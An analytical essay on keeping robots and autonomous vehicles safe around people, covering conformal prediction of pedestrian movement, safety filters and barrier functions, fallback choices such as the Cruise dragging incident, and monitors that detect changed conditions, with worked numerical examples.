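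Even when nothing changes, a low average miss rate can conceal a high miss rate for some people. Suppose nine out of ten encounters are with adults, whom the circles miss 1% of the time, and the tenth is with a child, whom they miss 41% of the time. The overall miss rate is 5%, so the guarantee still holds. On a street where half the pedestrians are children, the same circles would miss 21% of people.

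Engineers can calibrate separately for children. They need about 2,000 encounters in all to collect 199 with children, and the robot has to recognise a child when it meets one. The new circles would still be right only on average across children, and the misses may be mostly the children who run.

### Enlarging the region for a limited change

If engineers can bound how much behaviour will change, they can enlarge the region to match. One formula from Rahaman and colleagues allows every error to grow by up to ε and, at the same time, a share ρ of encounters to be replaced by anything at all. With 199 runs and a 5% error rate, the radius is the error at position 191 + 200ρ, counting from the smallest, plus ε. If ρ is 2% and ε is 10 centimetres, the radius is the 195th smallest error plus 10 centimetres.

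With 199 runs, the formula requires the largest error on record when ρ is 4%, and no finite circle is enough when ρ is higher. More data would allow a slightly higher ρ, but not one above 5%, because the replaced encounters alone could then use up the whole error rate.

The values of ε and ρ are also hard to know. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without some prior knowledge, and that engineers could tune it by trial. The guarantee fails if they set it too low, but a value high enough for every street in every season may produce circles that leave the robot no room to move.

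### Generating errors for the present surroundings

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the enlargement small by recalibrating for the crowd the robot faces. They assume that behaviour varies with something the robot can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. Using data from several settings, they train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the prediction errors typical of any given value of that quantity. On the street, the robot measures the quantity, generates several hundred artificial errors, sorts them and takes the error at the usual position in the list. It then enlarges the circles further to allow for differences between artificial and real errors. Generating errors directly is much quicker than generating whole walks and measuring the predictor's errors on them.

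They tested the method in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid one another. The robot drives along a corridor with two lanes while two other agents come towards it, one in each lane. In ten test environments these agents move slightly faster than in the original calibration data, and their destinations lie further and further to the side. The observed quantity is the agents' average sideways speed over a short period at the start. The diffusion model was trained on data from five of the environments. The other five were not used for training, but each lay between two training environments or right next to one.

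The target was 90% coverage, and the study compared four versions of the planner:

- The 2023 method of Lindemann and colleagues, with calibration data from a single setting. When it planned only once, at the start, it often violated the safety distance.
- Artificial errors without enlargement, which also led to violations.
- Artificial errors with an enlargement estimated from some test data. This version met the 90% target in all ten environments and was almost perfectly safe.
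- Artificial errors with an enlargement calculated from a mathematical bound on the diffusion model's own error, which did equally well.

Planning again at every step prevented many of the collisions, even where the circles missed more people than they should, because a robot that sees somebody leave a circle can still steer away. The study presents its coverage and safety rates only as a graph, so it is hard to say how many collisions the method prevents. It also tested the robot with two other agents in a corridor, far fewer than in a crowd.

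The 90% guarantee does not seem to follow for the fourth version, although it held in the simulations. The enlargement relies on a limit on how far any error can shift, but the mathematical bound only limits a kind of average difference between the artificial and the real errors. That average can be small even when a few errors are much larger.

Speed may be another obstacle. The simulated robot makes a new decision every 125 milliseconds. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer. Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors as well took longer, but the paper reports only that the total was under half a second. If the total were half a second, an agent moving at 1 metre per second would travel 50 centimetres before the robot responded.

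The method depends on observing the right quantity. Rahaman and colleagues show that the artificial errors match the real ones best when the robot uses the correct sideways speed, and that the match worsens as the value used gets further from the correct one. They did not test a change that leaves sideways speed the same. If schoolchildren replace commuters at the same density, a robot that observes only density will still generate errors for commuters. Detecting that a scene is unfamiliar in some other way is a separate task. The robot must also measure the quantity first, and the method assumes that the quantity then stays constant for the rest of the run.

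Artificial data do not solve the problem of rare harm either. A computer can generate a million errors overnight, but a model trained on a few thousand real runs has little information about what happens once in a million. In the enlargement formula, ρ must stay below the error rate, so for a rate of one in a million, engineers would have to know that the artificial errors are realistic in all but one case in a million.

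### Planning against a family of distributions

Distributionally robust planning also assumes that behaviour changes by a limited amount, but it uses this assumption when choosing a route. The planner accepts a route only if the collision probability is low enough under the worst distribution within a certain distance of the recorded data.

A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. A distance of 5 centimetres allows everybody to be 5 centimetres from their recorded positions, or 1% of people to be 5 metres away. If a robot keeps a metre clear of every recorded position, the worst distribution within 5 centimetres therefore puts 5% of people in its path. To reduce that to 1%, the robot has to keep 5 metres clear. The method protects against unusual behaviour that nobody recorded,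 but it can require a great deal of space.

Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) show in *Learn-To-Propagate* how to compute the distance from data instead of guessing it. They apply it to uncertainty in the robot's own starting position and movement, not to people. They divide the space of possible values into cells, count the samples in each and calculate the lowest and highest plausible probability of each cell. They use the largest Wasserstein distance consistent with those limits as the radius of the family.

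The radius can grow as the planner looks further ahead, because small differences in position may lead to larger ones. If it grows by 10% per step, it is almost seven times as large after 20 steps. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore recompute the radius at selected points along the route, using new samples from simulated runs.

The calculation assumes independent samples from the true source. It covers the risk that the samples are unrepresentative, which shrinks as their number grows, but not the risk that the source changes. Planners for crowds can put the same kind of family around recorded human movements, but if a school opens on the street, the old recordings don't show how much larger the radius should be.

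### Adjusting the region while the robot moves

A robot can correct its circles as it goes, without estimating how behaviour has changed. When the time of a forecast arrives, it checks whether the person is inside the circle. In a simple version that aims for a 10% miss rate, each miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius and each hit removes 1 centimetre. The radius stays level only if there are nine hits for every miss, so the miss rate settles at 10% in the long run. This works however people behave and however often their behaviour changes, as long as the forecast errors have some upper limit.

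But the result is an average over time. A robot that covers everybody for 54 minutes on quiet streets and nobody for six minutes at a school gate has still met its target for the hour. Rahaman and colleagues criticise adaptive methods for this reason. The correction also comes late, because the robot can't measure the error in a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed.

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, compared two ways of marking where people might move, using a simulated crowd of 20 people in a 12 by 12 metre area. One used circles, and the other used ellipses that stretch in the direction in which recent forecasts have been most wrong. Both adjust during the run and aim to contain 90% of people. In one test, people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second, much faster than in training.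 Ten seconds into the run, the circles for the next time step contained 52% of people and the ellipses 74%. At the next published reading, ten seconds later, both were back at about 90%. The average trip took 17 seconds, so by then most robots had reached their destination or hit someone.

In familiar crowds, the robot that used ellipses collided in 2.2% of runs. The rate was 13% when people merged into a narrow stream, 21% when they crossed the robot's route and 24% when three quarters of them sped up during the run. An earlier method that used circles had rates of 20%, 27% and 30% in those three cases. The ellipses did better partly because they covered 60% less ground on average than the circles and still contained more people.

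These results are consistent with the mathematics, because the robot did not meet its conditions. Li and colleagues capped the radius of the regions at 1 metre, and they acknowledge that the 90% is no longer guaranteed with this cap. Training also only penalised the robot for entering a region, and no planner prevented it from doing so.

### CoCoNav

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni et al., 2026) combines online adjustment with a check before each movement. The robot keeps a separate radius for each of 12 forecast steps, which it enlarges after a miss and shrinks after a hit. It also keeps a running total of excess misses and enlarges the radius further as the total grows, with no upper limit.

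Very large circles can leave a planner without any permitted path, so this planner penalises paths that enter them rather than forbidding them, and always finds a path. A checker then tests that path against the circles. If it fails, the checker tests a few alternatives, such as standing still, slowing down or braking in a turn, and finally ordinary braking. If that also fails, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no approved action.

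Guo and colleagues prove a limit on the share of time steps in which the robot comes too close to somebody. The limit is the sum of the chosen error rate, the share of steps in which the robot failed to track somebody or had no approved action, and a term that shrinks very slowly over time. With its main constant set to 1 for illustration, that last term is still 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million. The proof therefore guarantees little for a single trip. The limit also applies to time steps rather than people, so an error rate of 10% allows four seconds of being too close in a 40-second trip.

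The simulations covered three patterns of crowd movement with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, with ten trials of each combination. In the main comparison, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least eight of the ten trials in every setting and collided twice in 90 trials. A planner that reacts only to people's current positions collided in all ten trials in two of the settings with 8 pedestrians. An earlier planner adjusts its regions online but treats them as forbidden. It had few collisions, but it was so cautious that it never arrived in time when 8 people walked towards it. It took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav.

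Ten trials are too few to estimate a collision rate precisely. Guo and colleagues write that the rate was at most 10% throughout, but when they compared versions of the method in unstructured crowds of 8, the full version collided in 20% of trials. The rate for the same setting in the main comparison was 10%. The difference is one collision, which chance can easily explain. Even ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but report no collision or success rates for it.

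### Limiting how large the errors are

Ordinary conformal prediction counts a person 1 centimetre outside the circle the same as a person 2 metres outside it. Conformal risk control instead limits an average loss, which engineers can define so that large errors count for more. Gonzales and colleagues use it to set the margin of a safety filter, which checks each command from the main controller and changes it as little as possible. Their filter limits how quickly the robot may close the gap to a person, and the limit tightens as the gap shrinks.

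Whether a command satisfies this limit depends on what the person does next, which the robot can only predict. The loss is the amount by which the resulting error exceeds the margin, or zero if it doesn't. Gonzales and colleagues use simulated encounters to compute the smallest margin that keeps the average loss below 0.01. They then train a neural network to estimate the right margin for the current situation, so the robot is more cautious when people are harder to predict.

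They tested this in five simulated crowd settings, running 100 trials of each and using a model of human movement trained on data from real pedestrians. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Collisions | Violations of the safety limit | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without a margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Filter with a fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Filter with an adjusted margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
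| Planner that samples many routes | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

In a simpler test, one person walked towards the robot and passed at random on the left or the right. With the adjusted margin, the robot collided in 2% of 100 trials, violated the limit in 15% and reached its goal in 78%. With the fixed margin it never collided, but it reached its goal in only 14%.

The adjusted margin is clearly the best compromise of the four, but Gonzales and colleagues report that the robot did not exactly meet its target of being safe with a probability of 99%. They attribute this to the neural network's imperfect estimates of the margin and conclude that they cannot fully guarantee safety in practice. They add that the method will also perform worse if people behave differently from those in the training data.

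A further reason seems to be the choice of γ. The theorem guarantees safety with a probability of 1 − γ, and the experiments are meant to correspond to a γ of about 0.99, which, taken literally, guarantees safety with a probability of only about 1%. A 99% guarantee needs a γ of 0.01, and the proof then requires an additional margin of 0.01/γ, which is 1 instead of about 0.01. A robot that could otherwise stop 1 metre from somebody standing still would have to keep 1.41 metres away.

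Even then, the 99% would apply to a single time step of a tenth of a second. The head-on test lasts 80 steps. If each step has a 1% chance of failing and the failures occur in different runs, as many as 80% of runs could contain one. To guarantee 99% for the whole eight seconds this way, engineers would have to limit the failure probability to one in 8,000 per step. The additional margin would then grow from 1 to 80, and the robot would have to stay 9 metres away from a person standing still.

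## Overriding unsafe commands and choosing a fallback

A bound protects people only if something on the machine enforces it. A safety filter, like the one Gonzales and colleagues used, enforces it by checking the commands of the main controller, which is increasingly a large neural network that nobody can verify. The filter can be small enough to prove correct and test because it only checks whether the machine could still escape danger after a command, not whether the command is a good one.

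Engineers can therefore design the filter and the controller separately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on such filters, notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. A filter lets a company use the new controller in the meantime, provided the filter and its fallback are sound.

### One cycle of a safety filter

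Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a filter into a monitor that tests commands, a fallback that keeps the machine safe, and a rule for intervening. Suppose a delivery robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards someone who is standing still. It must stay half a metre away from them, and it has a margin of 1.5 metres before it reaches that limit. It brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the filter runs every 0.2 seconds:

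1. Receive the command. The controller commands 2.2 metres per second.
2. Test the next state. After 0.2 seconds the robot would be moving at 2.2 metres per second with 1.08 metres of margin left. Braking from that speed takes 1.21 metres, so the command fails.
3. Pass, alter or replace it. The filter can brake instead, or send the nearest command that passes, which is just under 2.09 metres per second. It would have passed a command of 2 metres per second unchanged.

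If a robot starts in a state from which it can brake in time, it will always be able to brake in time, as with the fail-safe plans of self-driving cars.

A real filter also needs up-to-date measurements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the measurements need justified error limits, the machine must be able to carry out the corrections, and there must be a fallback for when the filter's calculation finds no solution. The filter must also allow for delays. If a command takes an extra 0.2 seconds to reach the brakes, a robot moving at 2.2 metres per second travels 44 centimetres further, so the filter has to intervene that much earlier.

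### A barrier function for a robot approaching a person

A control barrier function makes the robot slow down gradually as it uses up its margin. Let d be the distance to the person and d₀ the clearance that the robot must keep. The margin is h = d − d₀, and the robot is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closing speed, c, is the rate at which the margin shrinks, so the condition becomes

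c ≤ α(d − d₀)

The permitted closing speed is α times the margin, which is the distance remaining beyond the required clearance, so it falls to zero at the clearance. A positive margin that starts at h(0) is still at least h(0)e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

The brakes limit α, because a robot that drives at the permitted speed towards someone standing still slows down at a rate of αc. For a top speed of 2.2 metres per second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, α can be at most 0.91.

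If α is 0.9 and the person is 2 metres away, a clearance of half a metre leaves a margin of 1.5 metres, and the permitted speed is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 metres per second. If the controller commands 2 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1.35. The robot covers 27 centimetres in the next 0.2 seconds, so the margin shrinks to 1.23 metres and the permitted speed falls to 1.11 metres per second. That requires braking at only 1.2 metres per second squared.

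When the person is also moving, the robot's speed limit is the permitted closing speed minus the person's speed towards it. If the permitted closing speed is 1.35 metres per second and the person walks towards the robot at 1.5, the robot's limit is −0.15 metres per second, so it would have to reverse. A robot that can't see behind itself should not reverse, so it needs a separate rule, such as standing still.

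A person standing still may also start walking without warning. Suppose they do so just after the filter has approved a speed of 1.35 metres per second. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, it and the person together cover 2.04 metres before it stops, slightly more than the gap between them. The designer can always assume a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, but then the robot has to stop about 2.2 metres from everybody.

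### Comparing filters

A switching filter leaves the controller's commands unchanged until the last moment, then switches to a backup controller. In the example of the robot and the stationary person, it would allow 2.2 metres per second until the margin is 1.21 metres, and then brake fully. The barrier function starts slowing the robot at 2.44 metres. From 2.44 metres, the robot takes 1.3 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the clearance with the switching filter and 3.6 seconds with the barrier function.

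That caution helps when the model is wrong. If wet leaves halve the braking and the filter does not detect this, the robot with the switching filter hits the person at 1.2 metres per second. With the barrier function, it stops 2 centimetres short of the clearance because it started braking twice as far away. An engineer could get a similar margin from a switching filter by assuming weaker brakes.

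Reachability analysis considers every manoeuvre the machine could make, whereas a backup controller tries only one, such as braking in a straight line. In a narrow corridor, the two methods give the same result. Where there is room to swerve, a filter based on reachability lets the robot get closer to an obstacle before intervening. These filters also often intervene by switching to another controller. Reachability analysis can allow for a worst-case disturbance, such as a gust of wind, but this makes the permitted region smaller.

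Calculating the safe region takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues did it for a model car on a race track, using five variables to describe the car's position, heading, speed and turning rate, and needed a grid of about 159 million points. Adding a variable with 50 possible values would make the grid 50 times larger, and ordinary hardware can handle about six variables. A barrier function needs only a small calculation in each cycle, but there is no general method for finding one. One standard construction, which ignores limits on steering and acceleration, classified as safe many states from which the same car could not have stayed on the track.

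For complicated machines, engineers can train a neural network to estimate the safe region, but the filter is then a learned component, which they can test by simulating many runs. If none of about 13,800 independent runs fails, a formula from Wang and colleagues puts the failure rate at no more than one in 1,000, with a one-in-a-million chance that an unlucky sample has made this bound wrong. The result applies only to the simulated machine and to starting states like those in the test.

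Switching also makes the robot jerk when the controller keeps driving towards the edge of the safe region, because the filter repeatedly takes control and gives it back. *Physical AI* therefore calls for rules about when the controller regains control. For example, the filter could wait until the margin has been half a metre larger than necessary for a full second.

### Checking a language model's driving decisions

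In *SanDRA*, the software describes the traffic in words, and a language model returns three ranked options, such as "decelerate, follow lane". The software translates each option into a logical formula and checks whether the car can carry it out safely. The car carries out the first option that passes, or its fail-safe plan if none does.

In simulated motorway traffic, an earlier language-model driver called DiLu crashed in 26% of runs. *SanDRA* crashed in 20% when its checker assumed that other vehicles would move in the most likely way, and in none of 90 runs when it allowed for their worst-case movements. It covered 8% less distance on average than DiLu. When the checker also enforced traffic rules, the car used its fail-safe action in 26% of time steps and covered 27% less distance. Many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake first.

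The gap between 20% and zero shows how much depends on the checker's predictions. When the checker used the most likely movements, the car sometimes reached a position where no safe action was left, so the fallback could not help. But each run lasted only six seconds, so the 90 runs without a crash total nine minutes of driving. The true crash rate could still be as high as about 3% per run. It could be even higher because the same ten starting situations were repeated three times in each traffic setting, so the runs were not fully independent.

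The checker took 0.03 seconds per decision on average, while the language model GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 111 metres in that time. The simulator must have paused for the answers, but real traffic would keep moving. A smaller model on a local computer answered in 0.7 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of actions took less time than waiting for the language model, so on a real road the checker could list the safe options before the model replied.

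### Checking a robot arm

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. Cameras and laser scanners build a map of occupied space around the arm. The software then computes a function that is zero on every obstacle and rises in the free space between them, and uses it in place of the margin h. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and whatever it is holding, and looks for the joint speeds that best follow the model's path.

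The map needs to be both detailed and quick to process. With 1-centimetre cells everywhere, the calculation took 262 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels about half a metre. Using small cells only around the task and 3-centimetre cells elsewhere cut the calculation time to 8.5 milliseconds, during which the hand travels less than 2 centimetres.

Wilkinson and colleagues ran 1,600 simulated trials of each version with obstacles in the way. They compared their filter with VLSA, an earlier one that protects only the gripper and avoids a single obstacle.

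| Version | Task completed | No collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| New filter, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| New filter | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

The new filter had about a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. Both completed about the same share of tasks without a collision, so most of the runs in which the new filter prevented a collision ended with the task unfinished. In tasks that varied the object to pick up, the new filter reduced completion from 49.5% to 39.0%. Sometimes the filter pushed the model off its path, and the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

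A robot arm using a filter backed by a proof still had collisions in 8.8% of trials. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons: obstacles that the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts with invisible shapes in the simulator that pushed the arm off course. The first two would also happen on a real robot.

In another test, a real arm put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball kept getting in its way. It completed the task twice in one continuous trial, and the safety function stayed positive throughout. This shows the system is fast enough to work, though one trial is little evidence of how often it would fail.

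To let the arm touch the banana and the bowl, the software deletes the boxes around them from the map of obstacles. If someone's hand is inside one of those boxes, the filter presumably no longer accounts for the hand either. To use this near people, a designer would have to keep hands on the map.

### Harms that a geometric filter cannot detect

A filter that measures only distance would let a robot carry a cup of hot tea over a child's head if the cup stayed 30 centimetres above the child. The filter has no information that the tea is hot or could spill. It would also let a robot block a fire exit or hand someone a knife blade-first.

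Engineers can express some of these harms as geometric limits. Tea spilled from a height of 1 metre takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor, so if the cup is moving at half a metre per second, the tea lands 23 centimetres ahead of where it spilled. The filter can treat the space under the cup, extended by at least that distance because a sudden jolt could throw the tea further, as part of the robot. This works only if the robot recognises that it is holding a hot drink, so the protection again depends on a learned component.

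Research has started on rules of this kind. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues, who used barrier functions to enforce constraints based on what objects mean. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that take their constraints in words, using 50 scenes per task. The filters reduced collisions compared with no filter, but collision rates stayed high in a grabbing task and a wiping task when the filters worked from camera images instead of exact object positions. If such filters still have trouble avoiding collisions, they are probably not ready to be the only protection against scalds.

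### When stopping is the wrong fallback

A stationary machine can still endanger people, although most of the filters above treat it as safe. If a robot arm has trapped a hand against a table, locking the arm's brakes keeps the hand trapped. A car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. On a motorway, a driver who approaches a stopped car at 30 metres per second, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 15 metres per second.

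In the vehicle industry, a minimal risk condition is the state that a fallback should reach, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, points out that bringing the machine to a particular state is a different task from keeping it inside a safe region, which is what a filter normally does. The review adds that handing control from one system to another can itself fail, and that research on algorithms gives this too little attention.

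On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour. This account comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

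Exponent found that the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. The woman's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not track her after the impact. A filter that compared the pull-over path with the people the car was tracking would therefore probably have approved the path. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

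Pulling over makes sense after a light knock on a busy road, because it lowers the risk of a second crash. After a car hits a person, any movement may injure them further. The Cruise car decided whether to pull over or stay put by classifying the impact, at a moment when the person had disappeared from its model of the scene. A safer rule would let the car move after a collision only if it has evidence that nobody is under it or against it. This will sometimes leave an undamaged car blocking a lane, but in a city that is usually a minor problem compared with injuring someone further.

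A fallback may also depend on the part that has failed. For example, a car cannot use broken cameras to find the hard shoulder. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore plans normal operation so that a safe fallback remains available if learned perception fails. It rejects the stricter approach of never relying on learned perception, because some tasks are impossible without it.

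### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

A wheeled robot with a broad base stays upright when an emergency stop cuts its power. A two-legged humanoid constantly adjusts its joints to balance, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

Treating a falling humanoid robot as a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall gives a rough idea of the danger. If the pole topples towards a 1-metre-tall child standing 1.4 metres away, its tip hits the child's head at about 4.5 metres per second. That is more than 15 times the speed calculated earlier for a robot arm hitting an adult's chest. A real humanoid would fold at the joints, so it might hit more slowly, but its landing point would be harder to predict.

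*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including ways of controlling a robot that has a fault or is falling. It also found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

ISO is developing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a conference on humanoids that it should appear around May 2028. The more than 120 experts from 17 countries working on it could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the standard covers any industrial mobile robot that needs power to stay upright, including four-legged and balancing wheeled ones.

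Given the physics, the standard probably has to specify what an emergency stop does when cutting the power is dangerous. One option is to stop the arms, keep the legs powered until the robot has knelt, and then switch it off. Balance control would then be a safety function, so the standard would need to limit how often it may fail. It would also have to set either a distance for people to keep or a limit on how hard a falling robot may hit them, and a test for whichever it sets. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it may not cover what a humanoid should do in a home.

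### A procedure for choosing a fallback

*Better Safe Than Sorry* describes self-driving car software with layered fallbacks. The software first tries the next-best manoeuvre, then the rest of the last plan, then the fail-safe plan, and finally an emergency stop that no checker has to approve. The stop must be simple and work without any knowledge of the surroundings. It can therefore leave a car standing on a level crossing, so engineers should make sure that the machine rarely needs it.

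They can work through the following steps in advance for each situation the machine may meet:

1. Contact. If the machine has touched someone, or can't rule it out, it stays still or releases the person it is pressing against. It moves off again only after somebody has checked, on the spot or remotely.
2. Working parts. Rule out every fallback that needs a failed sensor, brake or motor.
3. Balance and load. If the machine would fall or drop something without power, it keeps the power on until it has lowered itself or put the load down.
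4. Speed. Compare the stopping distance with the clear space ahead, and check how close the traffic behind is. Brake as gently as the space allows.
5. Place. Decide whether the machine could stay there until help arrives. If not, it continues slowly to the nearest place where it could, provided it can check the way.
6. People nearby. Near children, or anyone who can't easily move away, allow more distance and avoid manoeuvres that depend on people getting out of the way.

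The table applies these steps to six cases.

| Machine and speed | Place | Who is nearby | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, 2 m/s | Wide pavement | Adults walking | Brake and stand still |
| Delivery robot, 1 m/s | Tram tracks | Nobody in its path | Continue to the far kerb, then stop |
| Car, 9 m/s | Side street | Child at the kerb | Brake in its lane and stay there |
| Car, 30 m/s | Motorway, just past a bend | Fast traffic behind | Slow down gradually and move to the hard shoulder if the way is clear |
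| Car, stopped after a crash | Anywhere | A pedestrian it can no longer detect | Stay still and call for help |
| Humanoid carrying tea, 0.5 m/s | Canteen | Child 2 metres away | Stop walking, keep its balance, hold the cup level and away from the child |

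## Detecting that the surroundings have left the assumed conditions

A fallback chosen in advance helps only if something triggers it. The checker keeps using the values that engineers chose for braking and people's speed, so it cannot trigger the fallback when an assumption has failed. The monitor is responsible for detecting that failure.

Engineers can anticipate some changes, such as rain, a closed lane or the start of the school day, and write a rule for each. If nobody anticipated a change, a monitor can detect only that something differs from normal.

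### Rules for conditions that engineers can list

A rule must specify how to detect the condition and how to change the bound. The table gives four possible rules for the delivery robot.

| Condition | How the robot detects it | Change | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet leaves | Brief test of the brakes | Assume braking of 1 m/s² instead of 2 | The leaves start 10 metres further on |
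| School starting or ending | Clock and school calendar | Assume people move at up to 4 m/s instead of 1.5 | The school closes early that day |
| Closed pavement | The city's list of roadworks | Take another route | The crew starts before the city updates the list |
| Darkness | Light sensor | Drive more slowly, because the cameras see less far | A bright shop window lights up the sensor |

Rules that each set a gap for one change in conditions can fail when two changes happen together. Wet leaves alone increase the required gap from 3.6 to 6.5 metres, and running children alone increase it to 6.9 metres. With both changes, the formula gives 12.5 metres, so a robot that applied the larger of the two separate gaps would be far too close. Each rule should therefore change the inputs to the formula and let the robot recalculate the gap.

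Many dangerous conditions are easy to list. NHTSA (2026) reports that the Santa Monica crash happened within two blocks of a school during normal drop-off hours. A car can detect both conditions with a map and a clock.

### Signs of a change that nobody listed

Disagreement between sensors is one warning sign. Suppose a camera measures the distance to an object with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and a laser scanner with a typical error of 0.1 metres. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the two readings differ by more than 1.5 metres about 0.3% of the time. At ten comparisons a second, that gives a false alarm about every 31 seconds. Waiting for three alarms in a row cuts false alarms to about one a month but delays detection by a fifth of a second. In practice errors last longer than one reading, so false alarms would be more common. The method also misses any error that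 the sensors share. When the Serve robot hit the bus shelter in Chicago, none of its three sensor systems detected the glass, so comparing them would not have raised an alarm.

A machine can also compare what it senses with its map. Cones across a lane that the map shows as open create a mismatch, even if the software hasn't been trained to recognise cones. But a repainted line or a parked lorry also creates a mismatch, and a ramp closed only by a sign can go undetected because its shape still matches the map.

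Unusual-input detectors compare the current camera image with the images used to train the software. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Suppose there are only two, x₁ and x₂, which average zero in the training images and have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The detector calculates

D² = (x₁/1)² + (x₂/3)²

An image with a value of 3 for both features scores 9 + 1 = 10. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, a share e^(−s/2) of ordinary images scores above s, so a threshold of 9.2 gives false alarms on 1% of them. This image scores above the threshold and sets off the alarm. Real networks have hundreds of features, many of them correlated, so engineers use a general version of the formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, and set the threshold from recorded images.

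A detector's score measures how unfamiliar an image is, which is a poor guide to danger. A carnival float may score very high and be harmless. Three cones across a lane may score low because they change only a small part of the image, and so may a child at a kerb, who looks like thousands of children in the training data. Researchers often report how many false alarms a detector gives at the threshold that catches 95% of the unusual images in a test. A detector can do well on that measure if the unusual images are very different from ordinary ones, and still miss the cones.

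The last kind of monitor tracks prediction errors. In the earlier example, the robot's circles missed 5% of people in dry weather and 20% in rain. Suppose the robot raises an alarm when at least four of the last 20 people were outside their circles. A group of 20 sets off the alarm 1.6% of the time in dry weather and 59% of the time in rain. If the robot instead checks 50 people and requires at least seven misses, it detects the rain 90% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. At one encounter a minute, that takes 50 minutes. Fifty robots in the same district could pool their results and finish the check in one minute, but pooling would hide a change on a single street. Error tracking can detect a lasting change, but it doesn't help with a sudden first event, such as a child running out of a door.

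### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the change it looks for is rare. Suppose one road segment in 10,000 is closed, and a monitor detects 99% of closures and gives a false alarm on 1% of open segments. In a million segments there are 100 closures, of which it detects 99. It also gives 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is a real closure.

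If each segment is 200 metres long, a car gets an alarm about every 20 kilometres, or every 11 minutes at 30 metres per second. Stopping that often on a motorway would be more dangerous than most of the closures.

Adding a second monitor with the same accuracy can help or hurt, depending on how engineers combine the two. The table assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent.

| Rule for an alarm | Closures detected out of 100 | False alarms per million segments | Share of alarms that are real |
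|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Both monitors must agree | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Either monitor is enough | 99.99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring both monitors to agree removes almost all the false alarms but raises the number of missed closures from one to two. The monitors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. For example, a lorry carrying a stack of cones could cause both to raise a false alarm.

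Information from outside the car helps more. If the highway authority announces roadworks on certain segments, and one in five of those segments is closed when the car arrives, 96% of the single monitor's alarms there are real. A list of planned closures can therefore make the same monitor reliable instead of a nuisance, but only for closures on the list.

The car can also respond mildly enough to make false alarms tolerable. Slowing from 30 to 25 metres per second for one segment adds 1.3 seconds to the trip, which hardly matters if it happens once every 11 minutes. The car can reserve stronger responses for stronger evidence.

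### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The company had anticipated closed lanes. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that at the launch Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, named construction and police activity as things that can be different on freeways.

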